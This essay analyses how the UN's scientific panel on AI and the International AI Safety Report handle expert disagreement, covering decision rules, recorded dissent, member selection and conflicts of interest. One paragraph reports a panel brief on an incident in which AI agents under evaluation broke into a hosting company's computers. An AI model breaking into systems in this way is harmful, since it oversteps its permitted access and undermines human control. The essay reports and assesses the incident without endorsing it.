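# How an international scientific panel on AI can handle expert disagreement without becoming a regulator

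## What the AI panels have been asked to do

An international scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) is a group of experts who report to governments on what research shows about the technology. Two such groups exist. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, in August 2025. A separate group writes the International AI Safety Report, or AI Safety Report, a series that began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Both groups describe disagreements among researchers as well as findings that most researchers accept, and neither has the power to tell states what to do.

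Governments have reason to want such reports because companies hold much of the evidence about the most capable AI systems. In its first report, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Most governments, even in advanced economies, also lack the technical staff to follow the field. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which officials need evidence before they act but may get it too late to act on it. A report sent to every state at once at least gives a ministry without AI specialists the same starting point as one with many.

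### How an assessment differs from research, advice and regulation

Both groups produce scientific assessments, reports in which experts judge what existing research shows. Kowarsch (2014), in *What are scientific assessments?*, identified three features of these reports. The experts assemble and publish knowledge that bears on a public decision. They synthesise the studies instead of listing them, which forces them to judge how much confidence each finding deserves. They also cover rival viewpoints, including disputes over values as well as facts. The second feature separates an assessment from an ordinary literature review because the experts must make these judgements openly, whereas a reviewer can leave them unstated.

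According to Kowarsch, a research paper has one or a few authors and often takes less than a year, whereas a large international assessment usually has more than 100 authors and often takes four to seven years. The UN Panel, with 40 members and a report due every year, is small and fast by that standard.

Advice goes further than assessment because it includes a recommendation. The UN has tried both with AI. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that examined how countries might cooperate and in 2024 proposed new institutions, including the UN Panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* contrasts that "policy-oriented" group with the Panel, a standing body that produces scientific assessments. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, draws a similar line for academics who write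 for policymakers. Some of its papers argue for a course of action, which it counts as advocacy. In others, the academics act as an "honest broker", helping policymakers understand the evidence while trying to stay neutral about what to do with it.

A regulator is a body that sets binding rules, grants or refuses permission, or enforces compliance. The European Union regulates AI through its AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The UN Panel has none of these powers. Its members could conclude that incident reporting has worked well in aviation, but no company would have to report anything as a result.

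The boundary between assessment and advice causes the most trouble, and the usual phrase for it is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". An assessment is policy-relevant if it informs a decision that governments face, and policy-prescriptive if it recommends which option to take. The UN Panel found, for example, that AI models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A health ministry about to buy a chatbot for rural clinics needs to know that. Telling the ministry not to buy the chatbot would be prescriptive, since the choice also depends on the budget, how few doctors the clinics have and how much risk the public will accept. Kowarsch compares experts to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. He also reprints guidelines from an international assessment of agriculture, which recommend an "if…then" form for such cases: if a government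 takes this measure, then these effects are likely.

### The UN Panel

UN member states acted quickly on the Advisory Body's proposal. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI. After negotiations over the panel's design, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

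In the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states instructed the Panel to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They required "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" and let the Panel add thematic briefs on single topics as it sees fit. Because its mandate is to assess existing research, the Panel depends on what companies and academics have chosen to investigate and publish.

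In the preamble, states confined the Panel's activities to "the non-military domain", and the members have applied this limit strictly. Their first report leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that use is military.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to run an open call for members and recommend 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The 19 women and 21 men chosen serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers.

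Their appointment was more contentious than the resolution had been. The United States, which regarded the Panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

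The Panel has since published three documents. The first, the Preliminary Report of July 2026, covers seven domains, from the state of the technology to child safety and human rights. The members wrote it in about three months, over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, and described it as a baseline for wider consultation. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

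The other two documents are thematic briefs, and they show how much the Panel's task can vary. In the first, of September 2026, the members examined an incident in which AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members distinguished what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of human control or treat the uncertainty as reassurance. The second brief, of November 2026, is about how countries can build AI capacity. As Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported, the Panel described three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting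 openly available models, and building new ones. The members left each country to choose among them according to its needs, resources and priorities, which is close to Kowarsch's map-and-navigator arrangement.

The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that states created in the same resolution. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attend. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. Like the Panel, the Dialogue is not a regulator, but it is where political bargaining takes place. The co-chairs of the 2027 session will hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Panel's co-chairs also answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, and in its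 2027–28 session the Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. States therefore have considerable influence over the Panel's future, but no formal influence over its text. The UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, and the secretariat that supports the Panel does not direct its scientific work.

### The AI Safety Report and the IPCC

The AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and narrower in scope. Its chair is also Yoshua Bengio. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* traces the mandate to the Bletchley summit, where 30 countries and representatives of the European Union and the UN backed a synthesis of the evidence on the safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. The UK government commissioned the work, and its AI Safety Institute coordinated the interim version. Full editions followed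 in 2025 and 2026. The sponsors are one government and a group of summit participants, whereas the UN Panel answers to an assembly of 193 states. The subject is safety, whereas the UN Panel must also cover benefits, jobs, culture and the gap between rich and poor countries. Both series address disagreement, and the AI Safety Report marks areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". Because Bengio is involved in both and the UN Panel cites the AI Safety Report on several central points, including the evidence dilemma, readers should not count a claim that appears in both as two independent confirmations.

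Bengio has named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration for the AI Safety Report, and people who discuss the UN Panel constantly compare it with the IPCC too. The IPCC's members are governments, which meet in a plenary that sets the rules of procedure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, while experts assess the evidence and draft the reports. A full cycle takes six to seven years. The UN Panel was deliberately set up without a plenary or government approval. Oweke writes that developing countries had wanted some way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, but richer states opposed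 any opening for political influence.

### Reporting disagreement without prescribing policy

In the Preliminary Report, the members describe their mandate as documenting "scientific consensus and disagreements" while staying policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Only the second requirement comes from the states. Resolution 79/325 does not mention disagreement among experts or how to handle it. The Panel inferred the duty to document disagreement, which is reasonable because nobody can summarise an unsettled field honestly without doing so. But the two requirements are hard to meet together.

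The Preliminary Report cites two findings from 2025 on whether AI is putting people out of work. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the effects on employment, hours and wages were close to zero.

Suppose an assessment summarised this as "AI has so far had modest effects on employment". Few economists would call the sentence false, but a labour minister who read it would not learn that one study had found a steep fall in employment among young workers, or that researchers have not explained why the results differ. Its writers would have hidden a dispute, probably without meaning to, while looking for wording that everyone in the room could accept.

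Suppose they wrote that the effects "do not yet justify government intervention". That would be a political choice, even though it sounds like a cautious scientific statement. Whether a given loss among 22-year-olds justifies a retraining scheme or a tax on automation depends on what the policy costs and on how much a society cares about its young workers compared with the people who gain from cheaper services. Neither study measured that, and no better study could. Writing that the American figures require governments to act would be a political choice for the same reason.

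The Panel mostly avoided both errors here. Its members put the two results side by side, made no recommendation based on the comparison, and wrote elsewhere in the report that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market. They did go beyond the figures by treating the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That explanation may well be right, but it is not the only one possible. The American figure covers a single age group, and the results could also differ because the researchers counted different people or used different methods.

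Neutral-sounding words can favour one side, so a political choice can also enter long before anyone reaches a recommendation. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machines that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". That wording leaves out the people who design and train the machines, and Salvaggio argued that policies built on it will tend to leave them out too. The criticism is fair as a point about the definition but weaker about the whole report, where the members also trace harm to design and deployment decisions, in a passage that Salvaggio praised.

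The remedies for the two failures can work against each other. Findings with large consequences for policy are often the ones that experts contest most, so authors trying not to prescribe policy may omit or blur them, which also hides the dispute. Authors trying to record every dispute may present a disagreement over values as if more data could resolve it. The states that designed the UN Panel did not decide how its members should avoid both risks. The United Nations reported that, on the day of the appointments, the United Kingdom's representative urged the 40 members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public.

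## Setting the rules for decisions when experts disagree

A panel does best to choose its decision rule before its members know what they will disagree about. If it waits until a dispute has begun, members can already tell which side has more support. Those who expect to win will propose a vote, and those who expect to lose will insist on consensus. The panel will then have a second dispute, over the rule itself, and no agreed way to settle either. If members choose the rule earlier, they don't yet know which side they will be on, so they can judge the options on their merits.

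Changing a rule later is hard because the change usually has to be made under the old rule. When the IPCC (2026) collected views for a *Review of IPCC Principles and Procedures*, France complained that there was no mechanism for deciding when reports are due. So did Robert Vautard, a member of the Bureau, the elected group that gives the IPCC scientific and technical advice. Saudi Arabia and another Bureau member, Malak Nory, called consensus "a red line". As long as states decide by consensus, an objection like that is enough to block a change to that rule.

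A usable rule has to cover who decides, how many of them must agree, what goes into the report if too few do, and who is entitled to have an objection printed. Consensus here means that no participant still formally opposes a position, even if some privately doubt it.

### Rules that other bodies use or have considered

Principle 10 of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 1998, since amended) requires member states to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" when they take decisions or approve reports. If the body concerned judges consensus impossible, it settles procedural questions under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations. If members can't reach consensus on approving a report, they explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded.

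Where a disagreement is recorded depends on its subject. Scientific, technical and socio-economic differences belong in the scientific document itself, while differences over policy or procedure belong in the report of the session. A government that dislikes a finding because of what it implies for its coal industry can therefore record its objection in the session report, where readers won't mistake it for scientific doubt. If its objection is scientific, it appears in the document, where readers of the finding will see it. In either case, the government can object without blocking the scientific document.

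Skea (2025), in *Aspiring to consensus*, gave examples from the IPCC, which he chairs. In a footnote to the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions, Tuvalu objected to the words "low costs" for forest projects. Readers can check this objection because Tuvalu cited a page in the underlying report where the scientists had written that costs rise significantly once the alternative uses of the land are counted. Austria's footnote to a sentence about how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030 records only that Austria "could not agree with this statement", so readers cannot tell whether Austria disputed the estimate or simply opposed nuclear power. In its reservation to the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, Saudi Arabia argued that references to countries' climate pledges fell outside the agreed mandate, which is the kind of objection that Principle 10 assigns to the session report.

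Someone has to decide which kind each objection is, but Principle 10 does not specify who. That decision can itself be disputed. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) reports that scientists and governments in the IPCC's groups on climate impacts and on cutting emissions have disagreed over where facts end and values begin.

Officials gave the chair of the AI Safety Report final authority over its scope, choice of writers and content, including the wording. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and the UN comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

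Officials wrote these procedures for the two versions of the first report and planned to review them before later ones. The procedures allow quick publication because no adviser can hold it up. But only advisers have the right to a footnote. A scientist who drafts a chapter and loses an argument with the chair can't add one, even though that scientist may know the evidence better than a government's nominee.

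*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a voting system while states were still negotiating the UN Panel's design. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the annual report by consensus and include every credible position. A council of 40 states would then approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any single state could add a dissenting footnote. Two-thirds of 40 rounds up to 27, so 14 states could block changes to the experts' text or prevent the council from approving the report at all.

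Morse and colleagues acknowledged departing from the IPCC's practice. They argued that a panel reporting every year has less time to reach unanimity, and that AI raises a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel has covered. They also pointed out that the General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority on its most important questions. They compared the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties.

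The argument about speed is good. The analogy with treaties is weaker, because a country uses a reservation to tell other states which obligations it declines, whereas a scientific finding imposes no obligations. A state's footnote to a finding is useful only if it gives a scientific reason. The proposal would also have let 27 governments overrule the experts on what a study had found.

### What the UN Panel has settled

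States did not create such a council or adopt another decision rule in its place. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". That left the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to determine the rules of procedure. By contrast, the European Union requires its own scientific panel on AI to adopt rules on voting, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025).

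The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have published any rules of procedure since its first meeting in March 2026, and its FAQ does not explain how members make decisions. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press were still proposing procedures for it to adopt after its Preliminary Report came out (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

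Most of what outsiders know about how the Panel handles disagreement comes from the co-chairs' briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, available in an automatically generated transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). In response to questions from the European Union and the United Kingdom, Bengio said that members seek consensus, which sometimes means writing about matters on which "a sufficient majority" agrees. At their April meeting in Madrid, members also agreed on what to do if one of them objected so strongly to a statement that it held up the whole report. Each member would read the finished text and either sign off or not, and the report would state any disagreement at the end. Bengio said this meant that "no one can actually veto what the majority of the panel members think". Nobody used the option to disagree. Ressa added that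 any member could challenge wording or register that they could not support it, and that such dissent "stays visible".

This amounts to consensus with some kind of majority as a fallback, which is sensible for a panel with a yearly deadline. But Bengio did not say how large a "sufficient" majority is. Members also sign off on the whole report, but most disputes are about a sentence or a paragraph. A member who rejects one claim about jobs may not want to withhold support from everything the Panel has written about health, languages and children. The absence of formal dissent from the Preliminary Report is therefore hard to interpret. Negotiation may have met every objection, as Bengio suggested, or members may have found the only formal way to object too drastic. It is also unclear whether Ressa meant that dissent stays visible to readers or only to other members.

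### One disputed sentence under different rules

A hypothetical case shows how much these details matter. A panel of 40 experts is considering the sentence "AI has reduced employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it." Thirty-one accept it, six reject it because they think the studies have not ruled out other causes, and three abstain. The table applies to a panel that has published its rule, bases its thresholds on all 40 members, and does not publish the vote count.

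| Rule | What goes into the report | What a reader can learn about the split |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus with no fallback | Nothing, or a weaker sentence that the six will let pass | Nothing; one opponent could have had the same effect as six |
| Consensus with a fallback like Principle 10 | An account of the differing views | That members disagreed and why, but not how many were on each side |
| Two-thirds majority | The original sentence | That at least 27 members accepted it |
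| Simple majority | The original sentence | That at least 21 members accepted it |
| Chair's decision | The original sentence, a weaker one or none, as the chair judges best | What the chair concluded, and any objections that members may add as footnotes |

Without a fallback, the panel might settle on a weaker sentence, such as "Some studies find lower employment among young workers in exposed occupations, while others find little effect." All 40 members could accept that, but a labour minister would not learn that 31 of them thought the evidence supported a firmer conclusion. An evenly divided panel could have written the same sentence, and so could one in which 31 members rejected the original claim.

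If the panel voted instead, the minister would read the original sentence with no sign that six members rejected it, unless the panel also allowed dissenting notes. The sign-off that Bengio described might also hide the dissent, because all six could reject the sentence and still approve the report as a whole.

The panel also has to decide in advance how to count abstentions. When three of the 40 members abstain, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes if abstentions count toward the total and 25 if they don't. The original sentence passes under either rule. Had 26 members accepted it, 11 rejected it and 3 abstained, it would have passed only if abstentions were excluded, and members would have been arguing over which rule to use, already knowing the result each would give.

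Under any of the rules, a panel can fix much of this by publishing the count along with the six members' reason. The count alone could mislead, because a panel drawn from many disciplines is not a representative sample of labour economists. If the six objectors were the only labour economists on the panel, "31 to 6" would give readers the wrong idea of where the expertise lay.

### How the rules fail

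Under strict consensus, one participant can block a decision, which then usually gets postponed from one meeting to the next. Skea reported in May 2025 that states had held three plenary sessions without agreeing on a schedule for the main parts of the IPCC's next assessment. At one session, they also failed to agree on the previous session's report. Principle 10's fallback depends partly on these reports, where objections on policy and procedure are supposed to be recorded, so it can be delayed too.

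In the views that the IPCC collected for its March 2026 session, one Bureau member, Şiir Kilkis, called for contingency plans in case states fail to reach consensus on approving a report, and described the lack of such plans as "currently a void in the principles and procedures". This is slightly overstated, since Principle 10 provides for explaining and recording differences. But the principle does not specify whether a report with recorded objections counts as approved, or how many objectors can block one. The objectors are also members of the body that must judge whether consensus is impossible.

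Consensus can also fail when members are absent. Nory complained in the same document that the IPCC has no minimum attendance for approving a report, so a small number of members, mostly from developed countries, could approve important passages. Nory proposed requiring at least half the members to be present. The UN Panel has similar reasons to set a minimum. Its members have other jobs and live in many time zones, and Bengio told the General Assembly that most had two or three meetings a week. A smaller editorial group of volunteers made urgent drafting decisions. Any member could join its meetings, but some might miss the chance to object because a meeting took place during their night.

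Members can also avoid a veto by weakening a sentence until nobody objects to it. De Pryck and Hulme describe a dispute over the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that the projections were too conservative because the need for consensus had led the chapter's writers to discount new and still uncertain research on how ice sheets move. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues concluded that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Experts find it hardest to agree on low-probability outcomes, which can matter most to someone building a sea wall.

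Ressa described a similar pressure on the UN Panel. "Consensus has a cost", she told the General Assembly, because members who must agree "build toward the center". She asked states to read the Preliminary Report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But a government that has only the report cannot tell how much more concern individual members would have expressed, or whether some thought the report already expressed too much.

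The panel can detect dilution by comparing drafts and checking whether a sentence became vaguer without any change in the evidence. When members disagree only about a word, they can define it instead of weakening the sentence. The IPCC did this with "unabated" fossil fuels, which it defined in a footnote as fossil fuels used without substantial cuts in their emissions, for example by capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide.

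Letting the chair decide prevents deadlock and endless rewording, but the chair may be a party to the dispute. In AI this is likely, because the researchers eminent enough to chair a panel have usually taken public positions. At the June briefing Bengio, who chairs the AI Safety Report, said that in his opinion the world's "collective blind spot" was its failure to take seriously the different directions in which AI could develop. Experts disagree about how likely those directions are, and the 2024 procedures give the chair the final say on how the report describes that disagreement. This does not show that Bengio has used the power unfairly, but the procedures do not provide for a chair to step aside, and a reader who suspects bias cannot check. The UK government could let a deputy rule on questions where the chair has a published position, or ask the chair to give written reasons for overruling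 advisers. Appointing only people without opinions would be worse, because it would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

### Whether a panel should aim for consensus

These failures raise the question of whether consensus is the right goal. The traditional case for it assumes that competent people who reason properly from the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. On this view, if they disagree, either they have not tried hard enough to reconcile their views or somebody's values have got in the way. Consensus can also have practical benefits for the public and policymakers. De Pryck and Hulme recount that Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, wanted to bring order to what he saw as chaos in the public's understanding of climate science. The IPCC's agreed range for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, gave policymakers a common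 starting point. Experts can agree on a wide range like this one without agreeing on a single number.

De Pryck and Hulme set out several objections to requiring consensus. They cite an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. They also cite Beatty and Moore, who argued in 2010 that requiring consensus can do harm because a group that wants to protect its authority has a reason to agree too early or hide its disagreement. In Beatty and Moore's view, a scientific body's authority depends on the integrity of the process by which it reaches its conclusions. Other critics add that printing credible minority views can increase trust by showing readers that the process was fair.

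Advertising unanimity makes it easier for critics to use dissent against a panel. Defenders of consensus can reasonably object that opponents of action will exploit any dissent a panel publishes, and critics of the IPCC have tried to weaken its authority by attacking its consensus. But De Pryck and Hulme point out that many of these critics share the assumption that proper science ends in unanimity, which is why they think one dissenter is enough to discredit a finding. If a panel has already reported that 31 members accepted a claim and 6 did not, a critic who cites one of the six adds no new information.

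Some critics of consensus compare assessments with courts and parliaments, whose decisions carry authority without unanimity. The comparison is partly useful, because assessment panels also weigh evidence under rules. But a panel, unlike a court trying a defendant, can report that a question is open. Its findings also lack the legal force of a court ruling, so it has only its evidence and reasoning to rely on. Even a panel that votes therefore has to explain why the majority found the evidence persuasive.

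A panel's agreement is not always equally informative. De Pryck and Hulme summarise the philosopher Boaz Miller's proposal that consensus is a sign of knowledge when those who agree share standards of evidence and come from varied social backgrounds, and when separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion. The UN Panel does well on social variety. Ressa told the General Assembly that its members came from 33 countries and that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. It is more doubtful that they share standards of evidence, because the computer scientists, lawyers, doctors, philosophers and journalists among them are used to different kinds of proof. By her account, they also had roughly a month to argue everything out. Their agreement is good evidence that a finding does not merely reflect one country's interests, but weaker evidence that they all tested it in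 the same way.

Beatty and Moore object to requiring consensus, but they still allow for trying to reach it. Experts often discover through negotiation that they were using a word differently or had read different studies, and a panel that votes too soon misses those discoveries. De Pryck and Hulme make a related distinction between consensus as a process of negotiating between interpretations and consensus as a product, the least that everyone can accept. They conclude that voting, minority reports and structured surveys of experts' judgements may be the only way for the IPCC to stay authoritative as it moves into questions that involve values.

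The UN Panel already deals with many such questions, and the procedure Bengio described would let its members negotiate first and record what they could not resolve. But if authority depends on the integrity of the process, outsiders need to be able to see it, and a few remarks at a briefing are not enough. The members could write down the procedure before they start arguing over the text of the 2027 report, including a threshold, a minimum attendance and a way to dissent from a single sentence.

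## Choosing members, covering disciplines and managing interests

A right to dissent from individual sentences does little good if nobody on the panel holds the dissenting view. Disagreements reach a report through the panel's members, the studies they read and the reviewers who comment on their drafts. Members matter most, because they decide which studies to cite and which reviewers to believe. If all 40 members of a panel expected AI agents to take over most office work within five years, they might write a careful report without a single recorded objection, and readers would have no way to tell that the panel lacked sceptics.

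### What the selection criteria test

The IPCC's procedures call for author teams with a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and a balance of regions and of men and women. Some members of its Bureau want the IPCC to give the range of views more attention. In comments the IPCC collected for its March 2026 session, Eduardo Calvo warned that covering only one side risks "dangerous sectarianism". He wanted Bureau meetings to spend more time on science so that members would notice which views were missing. Cromwell Lukorito saw a tension between regional representation and expertise and proposed sub-criteria to deal with it.

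Bureau members also disagree about who selects authors. The chair reported "genuine confusion" over whether the leaders of each working group or the whole Bureau are responsible. Malak Nory replied that the rules are consistent, because each group selects its authors and the full Bureau then reviews the selection. Either way, a missing viewpoint is easy to overlook if each body assumes the other has checked for it.

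The selectors for the UN Panel looked first at expertise, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They then considered interdisciplinary perspective, region, gender and whether candidates came from developed or developing countries, and gave "due consideration" to nominations from states. According to the Inquirer, Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The complaint has some force, because the public criteria don't explain why the UN preferred these 40 people to more than 2,500 other applicants.

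Neither body's criteria cover whether experts hold opposed positions on the disputed questions. The IPCC comes closer because its criteria mention views, but a hydrologist, an economist and a sociologist can look like a range of views even if they agree on every contested point in a chapter. Regional balance brings in some disagreements, since a researcher who builds language tools in Kampala is likely to doubt claims about AI that rest on tests in English. But an expert's region is a poor guide to whether they think AI agents could escape human control.

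Before choosing members, the selectors could list the questions on which published findings conflict and check that at least one candidate could defend each main position. For the dispute over whether AI is reducing young workers' employment, they would want someone who finds the American evidence of a fall persuasive and someone who suspects another cause.

The obvious danger is false balance, because a crank could demand a seat to represent a neglected position. Selectors can reduce this danger by counting only positions with serious research behind them. They also shouldn't reserve seats for positions, because a member appointed to represent one has a reason never to change their mind. The present members of the UN Panel serve until February 2029, so it is too late to use the test in appointing them. They could still use it to pick outside experts, whom the UN General Assembly allows them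 to consult informally.

### The 40 members by field and employer

Thirty-two of the 40 members work mainly in computing or AI, by a rough count from the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Two are physicists, and the other six are a philosopher, a physician, a journalist, an economist, a specialist in children's rights and a specialist in AI governance. The count puts members under computing unless their biography gives another profession or main field. Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician and is now chief AI officer of the health charity PATH, therefore counts as the physician, and Leslie Teo, a former chief economist who now runs AI products, counts as the economist. Two computer scientists with joint posts in linguistics and public affairs count under computing.

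One of the seven domains in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is economic implications, and another is human rights, information and democracy. But no biography mentions law as a member's field, though some members may have legal training that their biographies omit. Teo may be the only member trained to find a flaw in a labour economist's statistics.

"Computing" is a broad label, and several of the 32 members it covers study how AI affects society. One of them, Mennatallah El-Assady, said in UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* that members were not treating AI only as a mathematical or algorithmic field. People in one discipline can still share teachers, conferences and assumptions. Four of the 40 panel members, for example, belong to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers.

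Twenty-six members have their main job at a university, eight at a company and four at a research institute, public programme or charity. Two biographies don't name a current employer. The eight companies are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, the mapping company CoastGIS and Rappler, the news site that Maria Ressa co-founded. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted only members with primary posts at big American technology firms and found four. Judging by the biographies, these are the members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

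The cap of two members per employer stops one company from dominating but does not limit the total share of members from industry. A member's main job also doesn't reveal all of their interests. At least three of the members at universities founded or co-founded AI companies, and their biographies don't list what shares they hold or who funds their laboratories.

### How disciplines differ over evidence

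Members from different fields can read the same studies and disagree about whether they prove anything. This could happen on a panel considering whether companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, harm children.

A computer scientist might send a chatbot thousands of messages like those a distressed teenager would write and count the dangerous replies. An economist would object that this count doesn't show how many children are harmed, and would want to compare similar children with and without access to the chatbot, ideally by assigning access at random. A child-development researcher might find an average effect of little use, because a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old understand a talking machine differently. That researcher would want to follow the same children for years, since a chatbot that relieves loneliness in the first month might make friendships harder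 to form later. A lawyer might give great weight to one well-documented death, because a court has to decide what happened in a particular case and who was responsible. The lawyer would also insist on distinguishing what a family alleges from what a court has found.

In the detailed findings of its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that court cases "allege" that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths. In the main takeaway for the same chapter, it wrote of "documented cases of serious harm including death". Both can be accurate, since the deaths are real and the lawsuits concern their cause. But a minister who reads only the takeaway could easily think that researchers or judges had already established the cause.

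A panel could combine these standards by putting all four specialists on one author team. They would have to agree on each sentence, so they would probably catch a problem like this one. Joint drafting is slow, though, and with 32 members from one broad field, members from other fields may be outnumbered on every team. A team may also settle for the kind of evidence that most of its members know how to judge.

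Separate working groups allow specialists to go deeper, but the groups can become inconsistent or lose contact with each other. The IPCC has three working groups, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and cutting emissions. Edvin Aldrian complained in the IPCC document that chapters apply the guidelines on uncertainty inconsistently, and Diana Urge-Vorsatz and Sonia Seneviratne asked for informal meetings where the Bureau's scientists could talk across groups.

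The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed working groups that would each report on one area and update that report six months later. A central committee of experts could use the groups' early findings to start the annual report. The groups would publish preliminary drafts, so outsiders could spot contradictions between them before the annual report came out.

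In cross-reading, one group drafts a passage and a member from another field reads it with a fixed question, such as "What would somebody in your discipline need to see before believing this?" This takes less time than either alternative, so it suits a panel that has three months to write a report, as the UN Panel had in 2026. But the same few people would have to read everything. If Teo has to check every economic claim and Sonia Livingstone every claim about children, the panel effectively has one reviewer for each subject, and outside readers would have to provide further review.

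Some relevant knowledge is never published in journals. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature, has had a formal approach to indigenous and local knowledge since 2017. It holds dialogue workshops in which indigenous peoples and local communities discuss an assessment's questions and drafts with its authors. The IPCC has no guidance on how to include such knowledge. Şiir Kilkis reported that participants in an IPCC workshop had reached consensus on including it, while Saudi Arabia wanted any inclusion to stay within each working group's agreed outline.

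An AI panel faces a similar problem with people who use AI systems in settings that researchers rarely study. The Preliminary Report includes a case in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members learned of it from a published study, but a Tigrinya-speaking nurse could have noticed the mistake much sooner. States told the UN Panel to assess existing research, and a nurse's account is not research until somebody collects and checks it. The members could ask for such accounts in a consultation and use them to identify where studies are missing, without treating them as proof of how common the errors are.

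### Ways of handling interests

A conflict of interest exists when a member has a financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality. Readers need some way to know about such an interest, even though it doesn't prove that the member's judgement is wrong or has been affected.

International bodies differ in how much they reveal about their members' interests. In a July 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden compared several of these bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each member's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. In the IPCC, individuals disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the forms.

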